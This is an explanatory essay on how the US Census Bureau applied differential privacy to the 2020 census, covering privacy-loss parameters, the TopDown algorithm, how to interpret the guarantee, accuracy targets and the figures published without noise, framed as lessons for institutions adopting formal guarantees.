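# Lessons from the 2020 US Census for institutions adopting provable guarantees, including AI safety assurances

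## What the Census Bureau promised and how the system worked

The 2020 US census recorded a population of over 331 million and a housing stock of over 140 million units. The Census Bureau, the federal agency that runs the count, added small random errors to most of the figures before publishing them. It chose the pattern of those errors to give its publishing method differential privacy, a mathematical property that limits how much any one person's answers can influence what is published. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee, meaning a mathematically proved statement that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions.

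The mathematics behind the Census Bureau's privacy technique was sound, but using it in the 2020 census set off years of dispute between the Bureau and the people who rely on its figures. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the technique from new Bureau products. Some researchers now want formal guarantees for AI systems, and the census provides an unusually full record of what happens when a public institution adopts one.

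### Two duties and one discarded method

The Census Bureau must publish population counts while keeping individual answers confidential. State populations determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and a 1975 statute, Public Law 94-171, requires the Bureau to send states the detailed counts they use to redraw legislative districts. Those counts go down to the census block, which held 29 people on average in 2010. Under Title 13 of the US Code, the Bureau may not publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person supplied. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an independent review by the National Academies, points out that the law does not define "identify". The word might cover only names and addresses, or also a person's race and age, and the Bureau came to read it broadly.

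From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping: before making its tables, it exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. After an experiment on its own 2010 data, the Bureau concluded that modern computers can rebuild individual records from the published tables, so it judged swapping inadequate for 2020. Critics dispute the experiment. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), an article by Bureau staff, swapping enough households to prevent such reconstruction would have seriously damaged the data.

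### The definition

Differential privacy belongs to a publishing method, never to a single table. To test a method for it, imagine two versions of the complete census file, x and x′, that are identical except for one record: in x′ somebody has replaced one person's answers with different ones. Two such files are neighbouring datasets. Write M for the method, which has a random element, so that the same file can produce many different outputs. Write E for any set of possible outputs. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, the technical account by the system's builders, use the standard definition: M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every E,

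P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

If we set δ aside for now, the chance that the Bureau publishes any particular output with your true record in the file is at most e^ε times the chance with a false record in its place, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss parameter. The same limit applies if the two files are swapped. At ε = 0 the two chances are equal and the output carries no information. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by about 11 percent, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. A larger ε means weaker protection and more accurate tables.

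The second number, δ (delta), is an allowance for violating that cap. It has to be tiny because a method that picks one person at random out of N and publishes their whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. Designers therefore normally keep δ below 1/N, which is about three in a billion for the 2020 population. The Bureau quoted its ε values at a δ of one in ten billion.

Differential privacy limits only what an observer can learn about a person because that person's own record was in the file. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for data users, illustrates this with a man named Bob who lives in Montana, where 89.4 percent of respondents in 2010 reported being White and no other race. Anyone who knows where Bob lives can guess his race with some confidence, and could do so even if Bob had never returned a form. Differential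 privacy does not prevent that kind of guess.

The definition of a record matters just as much, because the record is the unit of privacy. The unit was one person for the Bureau's population tables and one housing unit for its housing tables. A household was not a unit, so hiding the answers of a family of five, which has five person records, means applying the inequality five times. The cap then rises from e^ε to e^(5ε) when δ is zero. Neighbouring files can also be defined in different ways. The National Academies explain the idea by deleting a record, whereas the Bureau's version changes one, because the Bureau publishes the total population exactly and neighbouring files must therefore have the same number of people. The protection covers the contents of a record, including the person's block.

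### One count, one resident

On an invented block, twelve people, including a woman named Dana, reported being Hispanic. An observer knows everyone's answer except Dana's, and so knows that the true count is 12 if she answered yes and 11 if she answered no. The Bureau adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. That number is zero with probability 1/3, plus or minus one with probability 1/6 each, plus or minus two with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at every step. Early versions of the Bureau's system used this two-sided geometric pattern. Here ε = 0.69, so e^ε is about 2.

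| Published count | Chance if Dana answered yes | Chance if she answered no | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 12 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 13 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 2 |
| 14 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 2 |

Suppose the published figure is 14. An observer who thought yes and no equally likely should now put the odds at two to one for yes, a probability of 67 percent. A published figure of 10 would instead have lowered the probability to 33 percent. No published figure can change the odds by more than a factor of two, since even a very unlikely 40 is only twice as likely under a true count of 12 as under 11. An observer who began at nine to one for yes, perhaps because nearly everyone else on the block is Hispanic, could end at eighteen to one, or about 95 percent. The observer may therefore finish very confident about Dana without any breach of the guarantee, which limits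 only how much the published figure can change the observer's starting odds.

The cap held even though this observer knew every other answer on the block. This is the definition's main attraction for an agency that cannot know what data outsiders have.

### How the losses add up

A single noisy count limits what someone can learn about Dana's answer, but her answer also enters the counts for her census tract, county and state, and other tables that combine ethnicity with age or race. If each release can double the odds, then in the worst case two releases can quadruple them and ten can multiply them by 1,024. Under differential privacy's composition rule, the sum of the ε values of separate releases is a valid ε for all of them together. An agency can therefore fix a total in advance, called the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among its tables.

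Privacy loss comes from asking overlapping questions about the same people, not from the number of cells in a table. In a table of residents by race, Dana is counted in one cell, so changing her record alters at most two cells, the one she leaves and the one she enters, however many the table has. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* likens this accounting to double-entry bookkeeping and notes that it must continue for 72 years, until the National Archives releases the individual records on April 1, 2092.

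Adding up ε values is safe but wasteful, since it assumes that every release turns out as badly as it can at the same time. From September 2020 the Bureau kept its accounts in another measure, ρ (rho), which comes from a variant named zero-concentrated differential privacy. The requirement is that

D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα for every α greater than 1,

where D_α, the Rényi divergence of order α, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. Near α = 1 it is close to an average of the logarithm of the ratio in the table above, and larger values of α put more weight on rare, revealing outputs. The effect is to hold typical losses tightly while letting very unlikely outputs exceed any particular ε now and then.

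The sum of the ρ values is a valid ρ for the whole set of releases. The Bureau chose noise that follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. If σ is the noise's standard deviation and Δ is the most that changing one record can alter the answers (the square root of the summed squared changes), then ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), so halving the typical error quadruples ρ. For a table in which a changed record moves one person between two cells, Δ is √2 and ρ is 1/σ².

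Each ρ corresponds to a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and Abowd and colleagues warn that no single pair sums it up. The Bureau still gave the press a single pair for the first large file, with ε = 19.61. The file's final budget was ρ = 2.63, of which 2.56 went to tables about people and 0.07 to tables about housing. The Bureau converted these two parts to ε separately and added the results, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. Combining the parts before conversion gives a different ε, so the larger budget of April 2021 appears as 12.2 in the Bureau's press release and as 11.14 in the builders' paper.

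### The TopDown algorithm

A list of noisy counts would have satisfied the definition, but the Bureau's tabulation software requires one record per person and one per housing unit, and data users expect county populations to be whole numbers that add up to the state's. The Bureau's TopDown algorithm turns noisy counts into records that meet these requirements, in three steps.

The designers first split the budget, ρ, among six geographic levels (nation, state, county, tract, block group, block) and then, within each level, among groups of queries such as total population or race by voting age. In the final settings for people, the state level received 35 percent, specially drawn block groups 31, tracts 17, counties 11, blocks 4 and the nation the small remainder. Although state totals carry no noise, the state level received the largest share, most of which went to separating the population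 of tribal areas from the rest of each state. The query for a county's total population received a ρ of about 0.21, which by the formula above means noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 people. In a trial run on 2010 data, county totals differed from the original figures by 1.75 people on average, about what that noise alone would produce.

The program then takes noisy measurements. For each area at each level, it computes the true answers from the confidential file and adds a fresh random number to every one. The most detailed query has 2,016 cells for each area, covering every combination of race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of residence. Across the 5.9 million blocks where somebody might live, that makes nearly 12 billion cells. The builders estimated the job would need about 90 terabytes of random data. The errors average out to zero, but individual results can be absurd.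 In the handbook's worked example, noise of minus two changes a block's count from one child to minus one.

The last step makes the results consistent. The program starts with the nation as a whole, searching for the set of non-negative counts closest to the noisy measurements and rounding it to whole numbers. It keeps those national counts fixed and fits the state counts to add up to them, then does the same for the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks. In the handbook's example, five blocks have noisy totals of 102, 93, 48, 11 and 3, which sum to 257, but the block group containing them has already been set at 254. The program adjusts the block totals to 98, 91, 49, 11 and 5, and changes the noisy count of minus one to zero.

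Under a second theorem, post-processing, which means any change to the noisy figures made without looking at the confidential data again, adds no privacy loss. The cleaning can therefore make the figures less accurate but not less private. A few figures, called invariants, are an exception to this account because they receive no noise. The Bureau published them exactly, so they pass unchanged from the confidential file into the final step. They include the state populations.

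The Bureau also published the program code and the settings, which it could not do with swapping. Under differential privacy, only the random numbers have to stay secret.

### From the decision to the published files

The Bureau had used an early form of differential privacy in 2008 for OnTheMap, a product that shows where workers live and work, but it decided late to apply the method to the census. In 2017 the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee concluded that the protections used in 2010 were inadequate. That autumn, staff told a scientific advisory committee that they planned to use differential privacy. A public notice in July 2018 asked data users to justify the tables they used, but did not make clear how the Bureau would use the answers. The operational plan for the census first named the method in December 2018, about sixteen months before census day.

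The Bureau ran the 2010 census data through the new system and released the results as demonstration data so that users could judge the effects. The first set came out in October 2019 with a total ε of 6. At a workshop that December, users reported substantial inaccuracies for small places and small population groups. The Bureau released revised sets in May, September and November 2020, and two more versions in April 2021, at ρ = 0.1885 and ρ = 1.095.

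On June 8, 2021, the committee chose a final budget of ρ = 2.63, more than twice the larger of the April figures. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), the change reflected feedback from data users, and most of the increase went to total population and race-by-ethnicity counts for block groups and larger areas. Blocks' share of the budget for people fell from about half to 4 percent, so despite the larger total they received roughly a fifth of what the April version had given them.

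The state totals for dividing House seats were published in April 2021, without noise, and the redistricting file followed on August 12, 2021. The next large release, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, has tables on age, household type and home ownership. It came out on May 25, 2023, whereas its 2010 counterpart had come out in the summer of 2011. The National Academies blame the delay mainly on the decision to adopt an untested approach late in planning and with no fallback. They give the combined budget for the redistricting and Demographic and Housing Characteristics files as ε = 53, an example of composition. A further file, with detailed counts for some 1,500 racial, ethnic and tribal groups, was published on September 21, 2023. The Bureau used a different differentially private method for it, SafeTab-P, as its *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census* explains.

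### The parts of a formal guarantee

The phrase "provably private" runs together several things that can succeed or fail separately. In the census they were these:

- The property: neighbouring files must give nearly the same distribution of outputs. This is narrower than "nobody can guess your race", and it is a translation of Title 13, whose text contains nothing of the kind.
- The assumptions: outsiders cannot predict the random numbers, each person has one record, and nobody used the 2020 answers to tune the system. The builders tuned it on 2010 data for that last reason. Staff did compare the finished 2020 output with the confidential file to look for errors, a check that Abowd and colleagues concede does not strictly meet the standard, though it flagged nothing.
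- The parameter: ρ = 2.63. The theorems are equally true at 0.01 and at 100, so this number carries most of the practical meaning.
- The proof: a theorem about discrete Gaussian noise, together with the rules for composition and post-processing.
- The implementation: 461 files of Python, some 78,000 lines, running on top of a smaller general framework. The theorems apply to this code only if it does what the mathematics describes, and the Bureau's own plan warned that removing major bugs would take strict engineering standards, code review and outside audits.
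- The exceptions: the figures published exactly. Abowd and colleagues treat each as the equivalent of infinite privacy loss and leave them all out of the 2.63.

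## Turning the privacy parameter into terms people can judge

The privacy proof holds at every value of ρ, so it doesn't establish how much protection people in the census got from ε = 19.61, the figure the Census Bureau announced in June 2021. In an Associated Press story that News Center Maine ran that month, Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, said that the inventors of differential privacy would consider such a high value "pointless".

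WCNC's version of the same story compared ε to a dial with privacy at the low end and accuracy at the high end. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) had similarly put ε on a scale from zero, for perfect privacy, to infinity, for perfect accuracy. A reader who learns that ε is 19.61 still cannot tell from such a scale whether that is high. Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, note that experts don't agree on what counts as a "sufficiently small" ε, because the right value depends on the data and the question. They suggest stating how much the output would help an attacker guess a particular fact about someone.

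### The worst case

In the example of Dana's block, ε was 0.69, so the published count could at most double an observer's odds. The most the odds can be multiplied by is e^ε, which is about 330 million at ε = 19.61. An observer who first gave "yes" a one-in-a-million chance could then end up 99.7 percent sure of it.

| ε | Most the odds can change | An observer starting at 1% could reach | Starting at 50% |
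|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2 times | 2% | 67% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 7% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% | 98% |
| 19.61 | 330 million times | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The 330 million is the product of two caps, one of about 28 million for the tables on people (ε = 17.14) and one of about 12 for the tables on housing (ε = 2.47). Changing Dana's record affects only the tables on people, so 28 million is the fairer figure for her, though it is still too large to be reassuring.

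The Bureau's ε also comes with a δ of one in ten billion, which is even harder to interpret. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, a guide to the 2020 guarantee by Bureau staff and outside specialists, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) warn that people often mistake δ for the chance that the odds change by more than e^ε. δ actually limits the chance of an output that settles the question completely because it could occur with one record and never with the other. The noise in the census cannot produce such an output. They suspect that δ was introduced for mathematical convenience, and they propose a variant of the definition in which δ has the meaning people expect.

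Specialists also have trouble explaining the privacy parameter. The National Academies panel removed a statement about the likelihood ratio, the quantity that e^ε caps, after releasing a prepublication version of its report on the census.

### How often the worst case happens

An observer reaches the cap only if all the noise happens to point the same way. Suppose that the Bureau published two separate noisy answers to the question about Dana, each of them correct with probability 2/3. Each has an ε of 0.69, so the pair has an ε of 1.39 and can change the odds by a factor of four at most. If Dana's true answer is yes, the possibilities are:

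- Both noisy answers are yes, with probability 4/9, and the odds for yes rise fourfold.
- The answers contradict each other, also with probability 4/9, and the odds stay where they were.
- Both are no, with probability 1/9, and the odds for yes fall to a quarter. The observer is now more confident of something false.

In the real system, a person's record entered 65 groups of noisy counts, eleven at every geographic level except the nation, which had ten. The chance that the noise in all of them is unusually revealing about the same person is minute. When the noise is Gaussian, the logarithm of the change in odds follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. For the redistricting file, the mean is 2.63 and the standard deviation is 2.29. Half of the time, the odds in favour of the true answer rise by less than a factor of 14. A factor of 14 would take an observer from 50 percent confidence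 to 93 percent. One time in twenty, the odds rise by a factor of more than about 600. The chance that they rise by a factor of 330 million is below one in ten trillion.

These figures are still pessimistic in one respect. They are calculated for an observer who knows every other record in the country and has narrowed Dana's to two possibilities, and for the case where those two differ in as many of the noisy counts as any two records can.

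### Telling two records apart

The other way to interpret the parameter is to ask how well that observer could do on a test. Dana's record has two possible versions, A and B, and the observer decides whether the published figures are strong enough evidence for B to declare it the true record. Declaring B when A is true is a false alarm. The test is judged by how often it detects B when B is true, given the rate of false alarms the observer accepts, say 5 percent. If the figures are useless, the detection rate is also 5 percent, because the observer is guessing blindly.

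The success rate follows from ρ in a few steps:

1. Take one noisy count whose true value is higher by Δ under B than under A. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the two possibilities lie Δ/σ standard deviations apart.
2. An observer who combines many independent counts can add up the squares of these distances. The square of the total distance is therefore the sum of all the Δ²/σ².
3. Each count contributes Δ²/(2σ²) to ρ, so that sum is 2ρ. The entire file tells the observer as much as a single measurement in which A and B lie √(2ρ) standard deviations apart. For ρ = 2.63 the distance is 2.29.
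4. A bell curve has 5 percent of its area beyond 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the observer declares B when the measurement is more than 1.645 above A's centre. That threshold lies 0.65 below B's centre, and 74 percent of B's curve is above it.

The success rate is Φ(√(2ρ) − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For the tables on people alone, where ρ = 2.56, it is 73 percent. The derivation assumes continuous noise, but the Bureau's noise came in whole numbers, so Kifer and colleagues checked the result by simulation. They drew a million sets of noise for each of the two possibilities, using the Bureau's real settings, and again found a success rate of 74 percent.

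The guarantee therefore looks stronger to a reader who knows more about the system. Someone who knows only that ε is 19.61 can prove almost nothing, since that value allows a success rate of up to 99.9999997 percent. Knowing that ρ is 2.63 lowers the limit to 95 percent, but no further, because ρ has to cover every method with that budget, including one that uses it all to expose Dana. Deriving the 74 percent figure also requires the published noise settings.

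The choice of measure also changes how the Bureau's last decision looks. In its press release, the Bureau described 19.61 as "exponentially higher" than the 12.2 used for the April 2021 demonstration data, and the cap on the odds did rise about 1,650-fold. By the formula above, the success rate rose from 43 percent to 74 percent. The loss of protection was large on either measure, but only the success rate gives policymakers something to weigh against better counts for small towns.

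### What an observer could learn about one attribute

Few people care equally about everything in their record. Kifer and colleagues worked out separate results for particular concerns by adding up only the parts of the budget that bear on each. Consider somebody who does not mind revealing their neighbourhood but wants to hide the exact block. Moving a person between two blocks in the same specially drawn block group changes none of the counts for the block group, tract, county or state. Only the block-level counts change, and those received 165/4099 of the budget for people and 99/820 of the budget for housing. That makes

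ρ = 2.56 × 165/4099 + 0.07 × 99/820 ≈ 0.11.

The test then succeeds 12 percent of the time, not much better than blind guessing. The table gives their results for several other concerns. Its last column is a further calculation from the same model. It shows how often an observer who starts at 50 percent and picks the likelier answer would be right.

| What the observer wants to learn | ρ | Success at 5% false alarms | Right when starting from 50% |
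|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the record | 2.63 | 74% | 87% |
| Race, where the block within the tract would also reveal it | 1.32 | 49% | 79% |
| Race | 0.95 | 40% | 75% |
| Hispanic origin | 0.95 | 39% | 75% |
| Block, for someone who knows the tract | 0.93 | 39% | 75% |
| Block, for someone who knows the block group | 0.11 | 12% | 59% |

This is much more useful than a single number. The final settings gave strong protection to a person's exact block within its block group, but much less to their race. Kifer and colleagues concede that the guarantee for the whole record does not look strong.

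The choice of unit of privacy, such as whether the guarantee covers a person or a whole family, can matter as much as the choice of ρ. The results apply to one person at a time, but a family shares its block. If two adults and three children of the same race and origin move to another block, one count changes by two and another by three in both blocks. Because ρ depends on the square of each change, the family's privacy loss on the most detailed counts is 4 + 9 = 13 times one person's. By this calculation, ρ rises to about 1.4, and the success rate in the last row of the table rises from 12 percent to about 50 percent.

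The original definition, with δ at zero, limits the change in odds for any observer, however mistaken. The version used in the census limits it, with high probability, only for observers whose starting beliefs are right. Kifer and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 people who are all Hispanic and an observer who is certain that 99 of them are not and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the last person is. The observer therefore expects a true count of 0 or 1. A noisy count of 101.3 is wildly unlikely in either case, but it is slightly closer to 1, and updating on it moves the observer from 1 percent to near certainty that the last person is Hispanic. The observer should doubt the starting beliefs instead. The observer has learned nothing real about the last person, though that might not comfort someone who felt exposed by the conclusion.

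All these results also exclude the figures that the Bureau published exactly, and they cover only one file. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census DHC* announced separate settings for the next file, which describes the same people, and the privacy losses from the two files add up.

The timing limited how much this work could help. The Bureau's privacy team considered the practical meaning of different values of ρ when it advised the committee that set the budget, but it derived the tighter results afterwards, and the guide containing them is dated September 2022. In the summer of 2021, newspapers were reporting the figure 19.61. Kifer and colleagues also say they have no definitive answer to how an agency should choose among the possible trade-offs between false alarms and successes.

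### The accuracy target

Data users wanted to know how the parameter would affect their figures. They had complained that the November 2020 demonstration data still had unacceptable errors. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase* responded that all the test files so far had used the same fixed budget, and that the Bureau would now adjust the budget to meet "fitness-for-use targets".

Early in 2021 the Bureau announced such a target for the redistricting file. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements*, in any area with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's published share of the population should be within 5 percentage points of its enumerated share at least 95 percent of the time. If 360 of a town's 600 enumerated residents, or 60 percent, are White, a published share between 55 and 65 percent is within the margin.

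The target came from Justice Department sample cases that showed how states draw districts and how the department enforces the Voting Rights Act of 1965. States would draw the real districts only after the data came out, so the Bureau used three kinds of existing area as substitutes in its tests: block groups, census designated places (settlements without their own municipal government), and a custom set of areas of similar size. It then ran the TopDown algorithm many times with different settings and compared the results with the target.

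Unlike ε, this gave staff a test that a given setting would pass or fail, and that they could explain to a redistricting official in one sentence. Because errors in a group's share usually accompany errors in the total, the U.S. Census Bureau expected that tuning for shares would also make total populations more accurate.

But the target left out a good deal:

- Smaller groups. If the town of 600 has 12 Native American residents, the published figure could be 2 or 25 without missing the target.
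- Areas with fewer than 500 people, which include nearly all census blocks.
- The size of the misses. In the 5 percent of cases outside the range, an error of 6 points and an error of 40 count the same.
- Everything except race, ethnicity and, indirectly, total population.

The last omission matters because different uses of the data need the same budget allocated differently. Abowd and colleagues compare redistricting with the Bureau's yearly population estimates between censuses. Redistricting needs accurate counts by race, ethnicity and voting age in areas whose boundaries have not been drawn yet, so it benefits when more of the budget goes to blocks and block groups. The yearly estimates benefit more from budget given to tracts and counties, because they need total populations for about 85,000 areas with known boundaries and detailed ages for every county. A setting that passes a redistricting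 test may therefore be poor for the yearly estimates, and testing only for redistricting would not show this.

Neither the notice nor the June press release set a matching limit for privacy. The Bureau could have promised, for example, that no observer would infer a person's race with more than a 40 percent success rate at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The Bureau had said the committee would consider how each budget affected the protection of different characteristics at different levels of geography. The table above describes those effects, but the public had no comparable information when the Bureau decided.

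Even on accuracy, the explanation came late. The committee had already chosen the final settings when the Bureau responded to data users who asked for a way to assess the settings' effects. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* supplied error measures on July 1. The Bureau planned to release demonstration data made with those settings in September, after states had received the real redistricting file.

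### Explaining the number to the people it protects

The Census Bureau promises confidentiality to respondents, most of whom will never read a table of error measures. Two sets of experiments give some idea of what they could understand.

Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people for *I Need a Better Description* (2021). They asked about the kinds of leak that differential privacy guards against and tested descriptions like those used by companies and the press. People cared about such leaks and were more willing to share their data when a leak was less likely. But what they expected differential privacy to do varied haphazardly with the description they read, so some would have been wrong about any particular system.

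Those descriptions mostly leave the parameter out. In *What Are the Chances?*, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use it. They gave 963 participants an imagined request for personal data and one of several explanations of how the method would protect them. Some explanations compared the odds with and without sharing, either in words or in a picture. Others showed examples of noisy output, and one was a typical public description that omitted ε. The odds worked better than either the sample output or the typical description on measures that included how well people understood the risk. Participants who learned about ε were more willing to share their data than those who read the typical description, and they became less willing as the protection weakened.

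The census guarantee can be explained in the same format. For the question of race, the explanation could say, "Imagine someone who knows everyone else's answers and thinks you are equally likely to be one of two races. If they guess from our figures, they will be right about 75 times in 100, compared with 50 times without your answer." That is longer than "ε = 19.61", but a respondent could agree or object to it. It is unclear whether people would understand it, because the experiment involved a much simpler situation than a census with dozens of overlapping tables.

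### Criteria inside the guarantee

In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published individual records of the country's live births in 2014, protected by differential privacy with ε = 9.98. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed the release with stakeholders inside and outside the ministry. The participants turned what they wanted from the data into several quantitative criteria, which the publishing method incorporated.

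Checking whether a protected dataset is accurate enough requires comparing it with the confidential records, and the result reveals a little about those records. If an agency makes ten versions and publishes the best, its choice leaks information that the noise in the published version does not cover. Hod and Canetti used a 2019 algorithm by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar that picks among candidate datasets by their scores and counts the privacy loss from doing so. This allows the criteria to be part of the proof. The Census Bureau avoided the problem by tuning its system on 2010 data. It could therefore check its target only against the previous census, and had to assume that the settings would perform similarly on the new one.

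An agency with one dataset can adopt the Israeli approach more easily than one with thousands of users who want different things. The Israeli release's lower ε does not by itself make it more private than the census release. In the worst case, its guarantee still allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000, which is too much to reassure a worried mother. However, the guarantee has no δ, so it holds for every observer, including those with mistaken beliefs. It covers mothers and newborns for a single year, in a single release. A proper comparison would require analyzing the Israeli method as Kifer and colleagues analyzed the census.

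### What to ask of a claimed guarantee

An institution that buys or adopts differential privacy will usually have to rely on somebody else's description of it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the data. No value of ε above zero supports such an absolute promise. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025) explains what a buyer or an official should examine when judging such claims.

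NIST's draft of these guidelines shows the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid. The parameter ε is the smallest block, at the top, and the exposure of data during collection is the widest, at the bottom. The lower blocks matter because a small ε gives little protection if an intruder can copy the original records. Near and colleagues list this among their "hazards", since differential privacy protects what an organisation publishes but not necessarily what it stores. Another hazard is that the same noise distorts figures for small groups more than those for large ones.

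The guidelines do not recommend a value for ε. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, told NIST's news service that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness", and that an organisation must decide each time it applies the method. This is reasonable, but it leaves newcomers with little guidance except what others have done.

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, worked with Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan to interview people who use the method, and they found no consensus on how to choose ε. Their paper, *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019), proposed a public registry in which organisations would record their parameters and other design choices, so that newcomers could learn from them and outsiders could object to weak protection. In 2025 NIST published a report on a registry of this kind, which users of differential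 privacy would help to build.

The question of what an entry should contain is similar to one that *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study towards a privacy label for differential privacy, put to experts. They agreed on including ε, δ and any other measure of privacy loss in use, such as ρ. One expert called ε "a Rosetta Stone" for the different versions of the method. Another cautioned that relying mainly on ε gives a looser bound when a system tracks privacy loss in ρ. The Bureau's announced ε of 19.61 was a looser bound for this reason.

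The census suggests that a registry entry would need more than ε, δ and ρ. From those three numbers, a reader could establish that an observer's success rate was at most 95 percent. To derive the lower limits of 74 percent for a whole record and 12 percent for a block, the reader would also need to know how the Bureau had divided the privacy budget among its tables. The entry would also have to name the unit of privacy, or a family of five might mistake a guarantee about one person for one about their household.

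## Figures published exactly, and what they remove from the proof

Any description of the guarantee should include the invariants, the figures that the Census Bureau published without noise, because they determine which comparisons the proof covers.

### The exact figures of 2020 and 2010

The committee that later set the privacy budget settled the list on November 24, 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Invariants Set for 2020 Census Data Products* (2020). It has three entries, and Abowd and colleagues give the reasons for them:

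- The total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The Constitution bases House seats on an "actual Enumeration". Strictly, this means only that noise must not change the number of seats a state receives, but the committee thought exact populations were the most transparent and practical way to ensure that.
- The number of housing units in each census block. By law, the Bureau must let local governments check its address list late in each decade. It gives them these counts so that they can see where addresses may be missing.
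- The number of occupied group quarters of each type in each block. Group quarters are places such as prisons, dormitories and nursing homes. Local demographers use public information about them to help the Bureau keep its list current.

The figures published exactly for each block cover only buildings. A prison appears as a prison on the right block, but the published count of people in it includes noise.

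The committee decided against also publishing the exact population of tribal areas within each state, and instead gave those figures a large privacy-loss budget of their own. The U.S. Census Bureau expected this to be about as accurate as an exact count, while the guarantee would still cover tribal residents in states where very few of them live.

In 2010 the Bureau also held the total population and the voting-age population of every block exact. The Pew Research Center (2011) explained that each block's total was correct even where the Bureau had swapped households. Towns, counties and states are made up of blocks, so their totals were exact too. Of these population counts, the Bureau held only the state totals exact in 2020.

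*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains why the Bureau stopped publishing exact block totals. If a block's published total is exactly seven residents, every reconstruction of the records puts seven people there, so all seven records list the correct block. With noise in the total, the block is correct only by chance. Keeping the exact totals would also have made heavier swapping impractical, because the Bureau could not have found enough nearby pairs of households with the same numbers of adults and children.

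### Why an exact figure breaks the definition

Suppose the published population of Dana's state is exactly 600,000, and an observer already knows about the other 599,999 residents. The observer can be certain that the census counted Dana there. If her record had placed her in another state, the figure would have been 599,999.

In the notation of the definition, let x be the file with Dana in the state and x′ the neighbouring file with her elsewhere. The chance of publishing 600,000 is 1 under x and 0 under x′, so the inequality becomes

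1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ.

No finite ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, in which case the agency could publish anything. The Rényi divergence is also infinite for the same pair of files, so no finite ρ works either.

The post-processing theorem doesn't cover the exact figures, because the TopDown algorithm takes them directly from the confidential file. *Subspace Differential Privacy* (2021) therefore cautions that, when the exact figures are nontrivial, the usual guarantee "cannot be understood in its fullest sense".

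Still, differential privacy has included one exact figure, the number of records, since its original definition in 2006. The repair for the census treats the other exact figures the same way.

### The repaired guarantee

Write c(x) for the list of exact figures that a census file x would produce. The repaired guarantee applies only to pairs of files with c(x) = c(x′). If two such files differ in k people's records, then

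D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ k²ρα for every α greater than 1.

When k = 1, this is the Bureau's original requirement, restricted to files that agree on the figures published exactly. It must hold for any values of those figures, because the Bureau had to design its method before it knew the totals.

Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, proved that the TopDown algorithm meets this condition with the budget the Bureau announced, ρ = 2.63 for the redistricting file. It does so because the algorithm's final step uses the same exact figures for any two files that agree on them, so only the noisy measurements can help anyone tell the files apart. They also proved that the exceptions are necessary. If c omits any of the three kinds of exact figure, the algorithm does not satisfy the condition for any finite ρ.

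For Dana, the effect depends on what she wants to hide. Changing her race or ethnicity alters none of the exact figures, so the guarantee protects both just as before. Her block within the state is normally protected too, because moving her to another block with housing changes neither the state's population nor the number of housing units on either block.

Dana's state is different because any file that matches the exact figures and moves her across a state line must also move someone else in the opposite direction. That makes k = 2 and raises the limit to as much as four times ρ. The guarantee therefore limits how well an observer can tell "Dana here, Eric there" from "Eric here, Dana there". It does not hide Dana's state from someone who already knows where Eric and everyone else lives.

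### Building the exact figures into the noise

The TopDown algorithm adds noise and then removes it from the figures that must be published exactly. *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (Gong and Meng, 2020) proposed a method that needs no second step. An agency starts with an ordinary differentially private method, discards every possible output that doesn't match the figures it must disclose, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining outputs so that they sum to one.

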